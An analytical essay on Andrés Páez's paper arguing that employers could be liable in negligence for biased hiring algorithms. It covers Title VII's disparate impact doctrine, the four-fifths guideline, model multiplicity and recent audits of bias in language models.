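# Andrés Páez's "Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination" and legal accountability for AI

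## Páez's paper and the legal terms it uses

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system that sorts people for jobs, loans or housing puts some groups at an unfair disadvantage. In hiring, these systems are mostly machine learning models, which find patterns in past data, such as the résumés of earlier employees, and use those patterns to score new applicants. In *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2021) asked whether an American employer whose model discriminates could be liable for negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. He argues that the employer could be liable, but only if the law treated bias in hiring models as foreseeable by default and required the employer to show what it did to prevent it. He does not think existing law does this, and says it would take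 a change in tort law "that has not even been contemplated".

### Where the paper came from

Páez teaches philosophy at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá and belongs to a centre for research in artificial intelligence there. On 22 January 2021 he took a draft of the paper to a workshop at Duke's law school on "Black Box Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law". A black box model is one that turns inputs into outputs in a way nobody can readily explain. The finished article appeared later that year in the journal *Law and Contemporary Problems*, with almost the same argument. The draft's introduction relied on a new reading of foreseeability, the test of whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. The published introduction adds a shift in the burden of proof, which was already in the body of the draft. The title alludes to "Negligent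 Discrimination", a 1993 article in which the law professor David Oppenheimer argued that American employment discrimination law has room for a negligence theory.

Much of the material predates the workshop. In 2020, Páez and Natalia Ramírez-Bustamante, a law professor at the same university, wrote a paper in Spanish, *Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral*, which starts from a gap in Colombian law. Colombia's labour code covers only existing employment relationships, so rejected applicants have no claim of their own in the labour courts. Their remaining recourse is the constitutional right to equality, which they can enforce through a petition called the *tutela*. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez searched the case law from 1993 to 2020 and found fewer than a dozen rulings on the kinds of hiring discrimination they were looking for.

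They recommended that Colombia adopt a regime like that of the United States, where job applicants can sue over the effects of a hiring practice without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. They also wanted the employer to carry the burden of proof, which is the obligation to prove a point. The side that carries it loses if the evidence is missing. Under their proposal, intellectual property rights in the algorithm would not prevent internal and external audits.

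A year later Páez kept the catalogue of biased hiring tools, the list of obstacles to investigating them and the burden on the employer, but he changed the basis of liability. Under the Colombian proposal an employer would answer for the effects of its selection process, so a company that took every precaution and still produced a biased model would presumably be liable. Under a negligence standard it should not be, because it took care. Páez also became more critical of American law. In 2020 he treated the effects-based doctrine as the best tool available, despite its serious limits, but by 2021 he was looking for a replacement.

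### Title VII and its two doctrines

The underlying statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A group defined by one of these traits is called a protected class. Congress did not say in 1964 how a plaintiff should prove discrimination. According to Páez, two Supreme Court decisions filled that gap, and each led to a doctrine.

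Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, or openly classifying people by a protected trait for any reason. Páez ties it to *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), which let plaintiffs prove intent with circumstantial evidence. A qualified applicant from a protected class has an initial case if the employer rejected them and kept looking for people with the same qualifications. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and the applicant can try to show that the reason is a pretext, using evidence such as disparaging remarks or irregularities in the procedure. Since *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a plaintiff can also argue that discrimination was one "motivating factor" among several, and some scholars think this wording covers unconscious prejudice.

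Disparate impact is discrimination by effect, and it goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and a passing score on a standardized test for jobs that white workers had previously held. Neither requirement mentioned race. But Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez recount the figures in the case: 34% of white residents of North Carolina had the diploma, against 12% of Black residents, and 58% of white test-takers passed, against 6% of Black ones. The Court held that requirements with such effects violate Title VII, whatever the employer's motives, unless they have to do with the ability to do the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A case now runs in three steps:

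1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a protected class.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and a business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refused to use a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the employer's purpose equally well and excludes fewer members of the protected class.

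Páez argues that disparate treatment and disparate impact both fail against opaque models. Disparate treatment looks for intent, which a model does not have. Disparate impact has not required intent since *Griggs*, decided fifty years before he wrote, and he locates its failure mainly in the third step.

### The four-fifths guideline

Take an invented employer, a logistics company that trains its own model on the records of past staff and uses it to screen applicants for a supervisor's job. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. The model passes 50 of the men and 35 of the women, so the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio between them is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under a long-standing federal guideline, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, counts as a sign of disparate impact. The company would have had to pass 40 women to reach it. (By the same measure the *Griggs* figures come to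 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the test.)

A woman the model rejected now has evidence for the first step. The company answers that the model selects people who do the job well. If a court accepts that, she has to identify another screening method that works equally well and passes more women, say 45 of them, but she has never seen how the first model works.

The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb for evidence, so an employer can fall below it without breaking the law, or meet it and still be liable. One reason is that the ratio ignores the number of applicants. If 20 men and 20 women had applied and the model had passed ten men and seven women, the ratio would again be 0.70, but chance could easily produce a gap of three people. If 10,000 of each had applied and 5,000 men and 4,500 women had passed, the ratio would be 0.90, but chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for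 the gap. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez note that the test is whether the difference is statistically significant, and that nobody has settled how large it must be.

Some vendors adjust their models to meet the four-fifths threshold so that their clients never have to argue business necessity. Páez also worries that a model can meet the threshold and still predict much less accurately for one group than for another. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that comparing selection rates is a statistical method, not a legal theory of its own, and that data can also help to prove intent.

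The guideline may not last much longer. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Guidelines never had the force of a statute. The EEOC (2026) says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

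On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In the last step reported as of October, the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines were therefore still in place, though they had little official support left.

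Rescission would not abolish disparate impact, because the three steps are in the statute. The National Law Review stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies could go on using them. Employers would also lose an accepted method for proving that a selection procedure is job-related.

The Justice Department's opinion matters more for Páez's proposal than what happens to one ratio. According to Mondaq, the opinion would presume that common selection procedures are lawful, which pushes the burden of proof in the opposite direction from his proposal. The opinion does not bind the courts, and former leaders of the EEOC have disputed it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance* reported their reply after the agency had withdrawn a separate document, its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. They argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the disparate treatment and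 disparate impact provisions as compatible, and that the Department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

### Three standards from tort law

Páez maps the two doctrines onto tort law, the branch of civil law under which people sue over harm that others have done them. Tort law has three main standards of liability. Under an intent standard, the defendant is liable if it meant to cause the harm or knew that the harm was substantially certain to follow, as when someone throws a punch. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, as a company that blasts rock with explosives usually does. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

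A negligence claim has five elements: duty, breach, actual cause, proximate cause and harm. Suppose a shop mops its floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer falls and breaks her wrist. The shop has a duty of care towards its customers, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming them. It breached that duty because a reasonable shopkeeper would have put out a sign. The missing sign is the actual cause of the fall if she would not have fallen had there been one. It is also the proximate cause, because a fall is the kind of harm that makes a wet floor dangerous. If a burglar empties her house while she is in hospital, that loss would not have happened but for the fall either, but it is too remote for the shop to be liable for it. The fifth element, harm, is her broken wrist.

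Foreseeability bears on both breach and proximate cause in a negligence claim. Ignoring a risk that no reasonable person would have anticipated is not careless, and proximate cause extends only to foreseeable harm. A defendant who persuades a court that a model's bias was unforeseeable can therefore defeat the claim on either element, which is why Páez concentrates on foreseeability. He takes his definition of negligence from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who hold defendants responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

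Páez matches disparate treatment to intent and disparate impact to strict liability. This leaves no doctrine for negligence, the third basis of liability, and Oppenheimer's theory would fill that gap.

Disparate impact is only loosely comparable to strict liability. Páez partly concedes this in a footnote to the workshop draft, where he says that the *Griggs* Court did not use the term "strict liability" but that its test is equivalent in practice. The two are not quite equivalent, because the logistics company has a defence that the blasting company lacks. It can prove business necessity, and then it loses only if a less discriminatory alternative was available. An employer that loses on that ground could have avoided the harm without any sacrifice to its business, which looks much like carelessness. The gap Páez's scheme leaves for negligence is therefore smaller than it appears, since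 much of the difference between disparate impact and negligence as he conceives it is who has to prove what.

### Scope and reception

Páez discusses only American law and hiring, although he thinks the analysis would extend easily to other cases, such as racist ad targeting in Google searches. He later narrows his focus to employers that use their own models. He leaves open whether vendors, the companies that build and sell hiring tools, should be liable under Title VII.

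This last restriction excludes nearly all of his examples, which concern systems run by outside companies: job advertising on Google and Facebook, résumé search on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, and video interviews by the firm HireVue. The exception is a résumé scorer that Amazon built for itself and then abandoned. Some of the complaints he recounts also fall outside Title VII. Those against HireVue concerned older applicants and people with conditions such as autism or Parkinson's disease, and separate federal statutes cover age and disability.

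There is little evidence that later writers have taken up the negligence proposal. In *Cinco formas de discriminación algorítmica*, Cervera and Obiol Anaya (2025) describe five ways algorithms come to discriminate and cite Páez in a footnote to their introduction. The footnote supports a sentence that lists fields using machine learning, including recruitment, but does not concern negligence.

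## Why Páez thinks current discrimination law fails against hiring algorithms

Páez turns to negligence because he thinks a rejected applicant can hardly win under either existing doctrine. He takes most of his reasons from Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article on how models trained on large datasets come to discriminate and how Title VII would treat them. Páez's argument has four premises:

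1. Most bias in a trained model is unintended, so the applicant has no intent to prove.
2. Someone who does intend it can hide it behind a proxy, a permitted variable such as a postcode that stands in for a protected trait, and the result looks like an accident.
3. Courts readily accept that a hiring practice is job-related, so a disparate impact case comes down to whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.
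4. The alternative to a hiring model is a better model, and an applicant cannot show that one exists if the original is a black box or a vendor's secret.

### Bias without provable intent

A company can end up with a biased model without anyone there wanting one. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe a data-entry firm that judges its staff by their hours at work because it considers an unused computer a wasted resource. If the women in its records worked shorter hours because of duties at home, a model trained to predict hours will rank women lower. Páez puts more weight on the implicit prejudices of the people who train models, but in either case there is no plan to discriminate for a court to find.

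Algorithmic discrimination is no easier to prove when it is intentional. An employer that used a proxy for a protected trait can say it didn't know what the variable stood for. Barocas and Selbst point out that someone could also deliberately mislabel examples or skew the data collection, and the result would look just like carelessness. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a firm deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while and then trains a model on their records. The model will give later minority applicants lower scores, and its training data could look like those of a firm that had merely hired badly.

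Kleinberg and colleagues still think discrimination should be easier to prove against a model than against a manager, provided the company has kept its records. Whoever builds a model has to choose an outcome to predict, the variables the model may use and the data to train it on. An outsider who has all three can train a second model, and its predictions would differ from the first model's if someone had hidden a penalty for women in the first model's code. The choice of outcome can also be evidence of a pretext, for example if an employer says it trained the model to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most, but years of its performance reviews and promotions suggest otherwise.

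None of this catches a firm that rigged its training data, because an outsider who retrained on the same data would get the same model. Comparing the data with the firm's whole pool of past applicants might show that the sample was odd, but not why. Páez seems right about these hardest cases, but he goes too far in calling proof of disparate treatment "unfeasible" for algorithms in general, since some employers are much less subtle. Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) cites the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The case settled in 2023 for $365,000.

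Title VII may also offer a route that needs no proof of intent. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Pauline Kim (2017) agrees that courts would miss the real sources of bias if they applied existing doctrine mechanically, but she reads the text of Title VII as directly prohibiting what she calls classification bias. Páez mentions her disagreement with Barocas and Selbst only in a footnote. If she is right, the statute could still cover biased hiring algorithms even if the two familiar doctrines fail.

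### Alternatives that plaintiffs cannot name

Disparate impact avoids the problem of intent, and Páez accepts that its first two steps work much as they did before. He cites success rates from Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) to show how heavy the plaintiff's burden already is. Plaintiffs won 19.2% of disparate impact decisions in the federal appeals courts across seven of the years between 1984 and 2001, and 25.1% in the district courts across six of the years between 1983 and 2002.

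These cases predate machine learning in hiring, so the figures cannot show whether algorithms made cases harder to win. They also count only court decisions, not settlements. Selmi did find that the theory had an effect in one area, written employment tests. Most of the plaintiffs who won in the years after *Griggs* were challenging Southern employers that had a history of intentional discrimination and used unvalidated tests, meaning nobody had checked whether the scores were related to the job. A hiring model is more like a written test than a manager's impression, because it scores everyone by the same procedure. A plaintiff suing over an unvalidated model might therefore do better than the averages suggest.

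Validated tests are easier to defend. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a verbal test for police recruits that 57% of Black applicants and 13% of white applicants had failed. The case arose under the Constitution, but the Court also upheld the test by the standards of Title VII, partly because a study had linked the scores to performance in police training. Developers usually have similar evidence for a machine learning model, because they train it to find statistical links with some measure of performance. This is why Barocas and Selbst see business necessity as such an obstacle, and why Páez's third premise is fairly secure.

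The remaining issue is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Páez says that when a model is a black box, nobody can be certain whether other data or labels would have produced a fairer one. If the model belongs to a vendor, he calls the problem "unsolvable", since the employer cannot alter the model either. The record so far supports his pessimism. King and Wang (2024) report that apparently no plaintiff has ever persuaded a court that an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interest in making valid selections efficiently, which they attribute to a lack of money, data and expertise. But their finding covers all selection procedures, including paper tests that anyone can read, and plaintiffs were already losing on this point before black box models were introduced.

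### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Yunsieg Kim and Eisler, two American law professors, take the opposite view from writers like Páez. They think the human mind is the original black box, and that courts developed disparate impact to judge decisions by their results because nobody could observe the reasoning. An applicant's lawyer can run a model on a set of applications and compare the selection rates without knowing how the model works.

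Kim and Eisler also think algorithms solve a long-standing problem at the first step, where the plaintiff has to identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a case covering about 1.5 million women, the plaintiffs failed because Wal-Mart had left pay and promotion decisions to thousands of local managers, who used their discretion in different ways. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a company whose software screens applicants for many employers, a federal court in California called the recommendation system a "unified policy". In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over age discrimination.

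The same court had decided in 2024 that disparate impact claims could proceed against Workday itself, as an agent of the employers. This matters for Páez's fourth premise because a vendor, unlike its clients, can change the model. If other courts follow, plaintiffs will be able to bring these claims against a company that could fix the problem he calls "unsolvable".

Kim and Eisler point out that a developer can create alternatives to a model by removing a variable, retraining on more representative data or switching to a simpler model, and can then measure the difference, whereas nobody can redesign a manager's mind. They add that a company will struggle to justify a model it cannot explain, but this is doubtful. The police department in *Washington v. Davis* relied on a study of what the test scores predicted, and a company can commission the same kind of study for a model it does not understand.

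Kim and Eisler argue that few of these cases have succeeded because plaintiffs lack information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm screened them, let alone which one. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. The rejections often came outside business hours, and one came within an hour of his application. An applicant who does suspect an algorithm sees only their own result, but needs everyone's results by race or sex to make a case.

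The three proposed remedies are testers who send in fictitious applications, mandatory reports of outcomes by protected class, and a right for regulators to audit those outcomes. Fictitious applications would help least with disparate impact. Two résumés that differ only in the name show whether a model responds to names, but a model could ignore names and still reject more women because it gives higher scores to applicants with unbroken employment. Only the results for real applicants would reveal that.

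Páez's fourth premise therefore conflates two obstacles, opacity and secrecy. Opacity matters less than he thinks, because someone with the data can train other models and compare them without understanding any of them. He is right about how much secrecy matters, and his critics agree. Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic only if rules require companies to store the training data and every other component of the model and to open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

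### Model multiplicity

Computer scientists have since given a better answer to whether a fairer model of equal quality exists, a question Páez thought unanswerable. Most prediction tasks have many possible models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes on different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call this model multiplicity.

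The logistics company's model passed 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose the company had tested it on the records of 1,000 past employees, and it had judged 800 of them correctly. Of its 200 mistakes, 90 were capable women it had rated too low. A second model, trained on the same records with a slightly different set of variables, also judges 800 correctly, but it rates only 50 capable women too low. It passes 50 men and 44 women among the new applicants, a ratio of 0.88. The company would lose no accuracy by switching, but it has no reason to notice the second model unless it compares the two models' results by sex.

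Black and colleagues treat two models as equally accurate if their accuracy on the same test data differs by at most a small margin, ε. If a model is less accurate than the best the data allow, others with similar accuracy exist, and developers who look will almost certainly find one with a smaller disparity. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a very accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute, nobody knows beforehand which changes will help most, and searching costs money.

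The legal difficulty lies in the size of ε. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 records has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a rival model that scored 79% might be just as good. A court would have to decide whether such a model serves the employer's purpose equally well.

### Who should have to search

Black and colleagues propose to move this work to the defendant. To prove business necessity, a company whose model has a disparate impact would have to show, among other things, that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using the one it chose. They argue that a model is hardly necessary if the company could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Developers already compare many versions of a model for accuracy, so also comparing them for disparity would add little work. The larger the disparity, the more a company should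 have to spend on the search.

The main example comes from lending. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), used a stricter test than the four-fifths guideline. The test called for a search if a group's approval rate was below 0.90 of the comparison group's and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Black, Hispanic and female applicants all had lower approval rates, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The logistics company's second model, at 0.88, would also miss that threshold.

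The monitor then tried different combinations of input variables and training settings. It estimated the range in which the existing model was likely to perform and treated any alternative inside that range as equally good. It found a model that would probably have been a viable alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished the analysis.

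Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not this method of judging alternatives, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. It offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the benefits. The parties were still at an impasse over what counts as comparable performance when Relman Colfax published its final report in March 2024.

The case shows that a search can succeed, but also how poor a plaintiff's chances are. Black and colleagues report that a specialist firm needed most of two years, even with the company's cooperation, and the company still disputed the result. An applicant suing an employer would start without the data. A search may be harder still in hiring, because an employer often has only a manager's opinion of how someone did the job, whereas a lender can see whether a borrower repaid.

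A court could require employers to search for less discriminatory alternatives without new legislation, but the easier reading of the statute is against it. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative with a smaller racial impact. The Supreme Court mentioned in passing in 1975 that plaintiffs could offer alternatives themselves, and this became the third step. Congress put that burden on plaintiffs in 1991, but it defined an alternative only by reference to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, which was unclear. Black and colleagues argue that this history leaves room for a duty to search at the second step, and they cite a 2006 appeals decision that treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. They also rely on the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, under which employers should look for alternatives, but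 the EEOC plans to rescind those guidelines.

If courts did adopt the duty to search that Black and colleagues propose, disparate impact would work much better against algorithms than Páez believes, and he would have less reason to replace it. But they agree with him about the burden of proof. They think it makes little sense to ask the plaintiff for a better model and would instead ask what reasonable steps the defendant took to find one. Páez had asked for nearly the same thing three years earlier, calling it negligence. The remaining difference is that under the duty to search, plaintiffs could still win against a careful company by identifying an alternative it had overlooked.

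### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 plaintiffs have also faced a political obstacle. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate impact liability. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 added a constitutional argument for the policy, though Kim and Eisler note that a later administration could overrule it.

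Some opponents go further and deny that Title VII has ever contained disparate impact liability. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, published an article making this argument. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 1991 amendments, which set out when a plaintiff establishes an unlawful practice "based on disparate impact". The constitutional objection is more serious. Kim and Eisler read the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case, as a sign that the Court now interprets laws against discriminatory effects narrowly. They also warn that correcting a model may require developers to consider race, which the Court increasingly distrusts. Black and colleagues reply that a developer who compares the racial effects of two models is not making decisions about individuals based on their race.

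Private plaintiffs can still sue, though they must first file a charge with the EEOC and wait for the agency to close it. Illinois makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) defends the doctrine partly because the threat of liability gives developers a reason to test and correct their models, and private and state suits preserve some of that threat.

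The political obstacle is separate from the evidentiary one that Páez described in 2021, when federal agencies still supported disparate impact. Even if a new president reversed the policy, applicants still couldn't see how a model had treated everyone else. But the agencies' retreat makes the evidentiary problem worse, because the EEOC can subpoena an employer's records while investigating a charge, whereas an applicant usually has to get a lawsuit past its first stage before a court will order the employer to hand over anything.

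## The argument for treating biased hiring algorithms as negligence

Páez bases his proposal on Oppenheimer's *Negligent Discrimination* (1993), which argues that employers owe applicants and staff a duty of care. An employer breaches that duty if it discriminates when it could have avoided doing so without compromising its legitimate interests. Liability depends on what the employer knew or should have known about the effects of its practice and whether it could have prevented them, not on whether anyone intended harm.

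This is very close to the last step of a disparate impact case, where the plaintiff wins by proving that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, quotes Oppenheimer's remark that the test for alternatives "encourages the consideration of a negligence theory". Selbst, who wrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact* with Barocas, thinks disparate impact is already about fault. Even a perfect test of merit would exclude more members of groups that have had fewer chances to qualify, so without the business necessity defence, employers would be strictly liable for inequality they did not create.

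Negligence would still change what a plaintiff has to prove. The word "refuses" in the statute suggests that the employer knew of an alternative. The invented logistics company never compared its two models by sex, so it is hard to say that it refused the fairer one, but a court could easily find that it should have compared them. Remedies might differ too. Since 1991 a plaintiff who wins on disparate impact alone can get back pay but not compensatory damages, which Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination. Páez does not discuss remedies.

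### Errors that nobody can explain

Páez raises the main objection himself. He takes Hart and Honoré's test of foreseeable and preventable harm to require the plaintiff to prove that the employer knew the particular causal mechanism behind the discrimination, and nobody knows that mechanism when the model is a black box. He quotes Selbst, who thought it "essentially impossible" to say that anyone should have foreseen an error by a model that cannot be interpreted or explained.

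The plaintiff could instead try to show that different inputs would have produced a fairer result. Researchers can estimate which inputs drove a model's decision without knowing its internal structure. Páez replies that nobody knows in advance which change would help, and he doubts that a court would order a costly rebuild to find out. It then seems that no level of care would have prevented the harm.

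Páez makes the objection stronger than it needs to be. Selbst concludes that current doctrine would probably count such errors as foreseeable, because courts do not require anyone to foresee exactly how harm comes about. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool knows that it will sometimes be wrong and that a patient will suffer. Selbst worries that the doctor cannot tell which diagnoses are wrong. A court would have to hold her liable for all of the tool's errors or for none, and he doubts that courts would choose all. He therefore calls the errors functionally unforeseeable.

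An employer is better placed than the doctor because it does not have to spot a single mistaken rejection. A model's discrimination appears as a pattern in the pass rates, which the company can check before it rejects anyone, even if the model is a black box. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law* on injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, makes the related argument that excusing a developer because the harm came about in a new or obscure way puts responsibility in the wrong place. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* accepts that the gap is real but argues that the law can narrow it by tying liability to the reason a system failed.

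Selbst has another objection, which Páez does not address and which I think does more damage to a pure tort theory.

Negligence law does not require harm to be spread evenly. Suppose a diagnostic tool is slightly better than doctors at finding a disease in women and much better at finding it in men. A woman it misdiagnoses cannot claim negligence on the ground that it works better for men, because using a tool that is safer for everyone was reasonable. Selbst concludes that negligence has no effective answer to bias, and he lists employment among the areas that tort law does not regulate. Páez's argument avoids this objection only if the duty not to discriminate comes from Title VII and negligence supplies only the standard of care.

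### Foreseeable by default

Páez considers discrimination by hiring models "foreseeable by default" because so much evidence of their bias had accumulated by 2021. He therefore argues that every employer's duty of care should include precautions against bias. A plaintiff would need to show only that the employer took none, and the employer would have to produce evidence of its efforts. The woman rejected by the logistics company would no longer have to describe a better model.

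Much of his evidence concerns advertising. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran 21 experiments on Google's ads with 17,370 simulated users and collected more than 600,000 ads. In the most striking result, which Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez cite, Google showed one ad for work paying over $200,000 about 1,800 times to simulated men and 300 times to the same number of simulated women. The Carnegie Mellon researchers could not explain the difference.

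Another team placed three job ads on Facebook and specified the same target audience for each. The people who saw the ad for lumber jobs were 72% white and 90% male. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ad were 85% female, and those who saw the taxi company ad were 75% Black. Facebook's algorithm had predicted which users would find each ad relevant, based partly on the ad's images and the users' past clicks.

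A study of the résumé search engines at Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder covered 35 job titles in 20 American cities and more than 855,000 candidates. The engines ranked men and women with similar features only slightly apart. The overall distribution of ranks was more uneven, and the engines consistently favoured men for 12 of the 35 jobs.

The complaint against HireVue is weaker evidence. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, which said that facial movements accounted for 29% of a candidate's score. The center argued that scoring facial movements could penalize people with autism or depression, but Páez cites no measured gap in scores. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it was halting facial analysis.

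Amazon's abandoned hiring tool fits Páez's argument best, because an employer built it for its own use. Its engineers made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés from a workforce that was 63% male. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's tennis club. After the engineers corrected this, the models still gave higher scores for verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. The public learned of the project only because an insider told Reuters.

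### Recent audits of language models

An employer can now also screen résumés with a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, without training a model on its own records. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 of these models. The researchers wrote pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They matched the profiles to 6,006 real job postings and asked each model whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

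The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Gao and colleagues followed the design of a field experiment on large American companies, which found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80.

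In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found less bias in either direction. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In the hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the gap by race was 0.2 points, well within chance. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped about as much as any demographic trait.

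The two audits provide little evidence about a model like the logistics company's because they varied only names. A model trained on past staff can give no weight to names and still exclude women based on their employment histories. The audits do show that evidence about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### How likely bias has to be

Páez first says that hiring models are "very likely to be biased" and later that most algorithmic hiring practices are discriminatory. A handful of cases cannot establish either claim, because they are not a random sample of the models in use and studies that find bias attract more attention than those that don't. Companies also conceal their failures, as Páez points out, so the true rate of bias could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

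A duty of care does not depend on most models being biased. Most people who cross a wet floor do not fall, but a shop still has to put out a sign, because falls are common enough and a sign is easy to put out. Comparing a model's pass rates by race and sex is also easy if the company has the data, and Amazon's experience alone would put a reasonable employer on notice of the risk.

The shift in the burden of proof is harder to justify this way. If only a third of untested models were biased, a presumption that any untested model had discriminated would be wrong two times out of three. Páez could better argue that the employer, not the applicant, holds the records. That would justify making the employer produce them even if bias were fairly rare.

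An employer that uses an untested model can foresee that it may wrongly exclude people by race or sex, even if the employer cannot say which group it will disadvantage. Title VII protects men and white applicants too, so the bias could be unlawful in either direction. But the direction matters for the individual claim, so a Black applicant rejected by Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, should not benefit from a presumption that it disfavours Black applicants. Taking care also requires an employer to measure the bias before adjusting the model, because a correction based on the employer's guess about the direction may make the disparity worse.

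Páez's appeal to the date could also weaken his argument. If audits of new models keep finding little or no bias, employers that use them will argue that discrimination is no longer foreseeable by default.

### How much care is enough

Páez's article uses three different standards for negligence. In one passage, the plaintiff wins by showing "the absence of any precautionary measures", so a single precaution might defeat the claim. Elsewhere he calls his proposal a standard of reasonable care. His discussion of causation requires the employer to have taken "every possible measure" to eliminate the model's harmful effects, which is nearly strict liability because an employer can always try another model.

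The table below shows whether the logistics company has breached its duty under each standard in three versions of its case. The choice of standard changes the outcome in two of them.

| What the company did | Any precaution | Reasonable care | Every possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not test | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Tested competently but missed the bias | No breach | No breach | Breach |
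| Found the bias and ignored it | No breach | Breach | Breach |

If the company never compared the model's results by sex, it breached its duty of care on any reading of that duty. The proposal would help applicants most in this situation, because the same company could well win a disparate impact case.

Suppose the company did test the model on its past staff, and the model passed 50% of the men and 47% of the women. But the women who apply have more career breaks than the women the company had hired before, and only 35% of them pass. A reasonable employer could make the mistake of relying on that test. Even specialists can misread a test. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find a large racial gap when they reworded their instructions, but the gap disappeared once they noticed that the two groups had different applications.

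The rejected women would lose under a standard of reasonable care, though they suffered the same harm as in the first case. They would still have a disparate impact claim, because taking reasonable care is not a defence to it. Páez's proposal would therefore leave some applicants worse off if negligence replaced disparate impact instead of supplementing it. The company would lose its defence under negligence once it had the real applicants' results, because it should then know about the gap.

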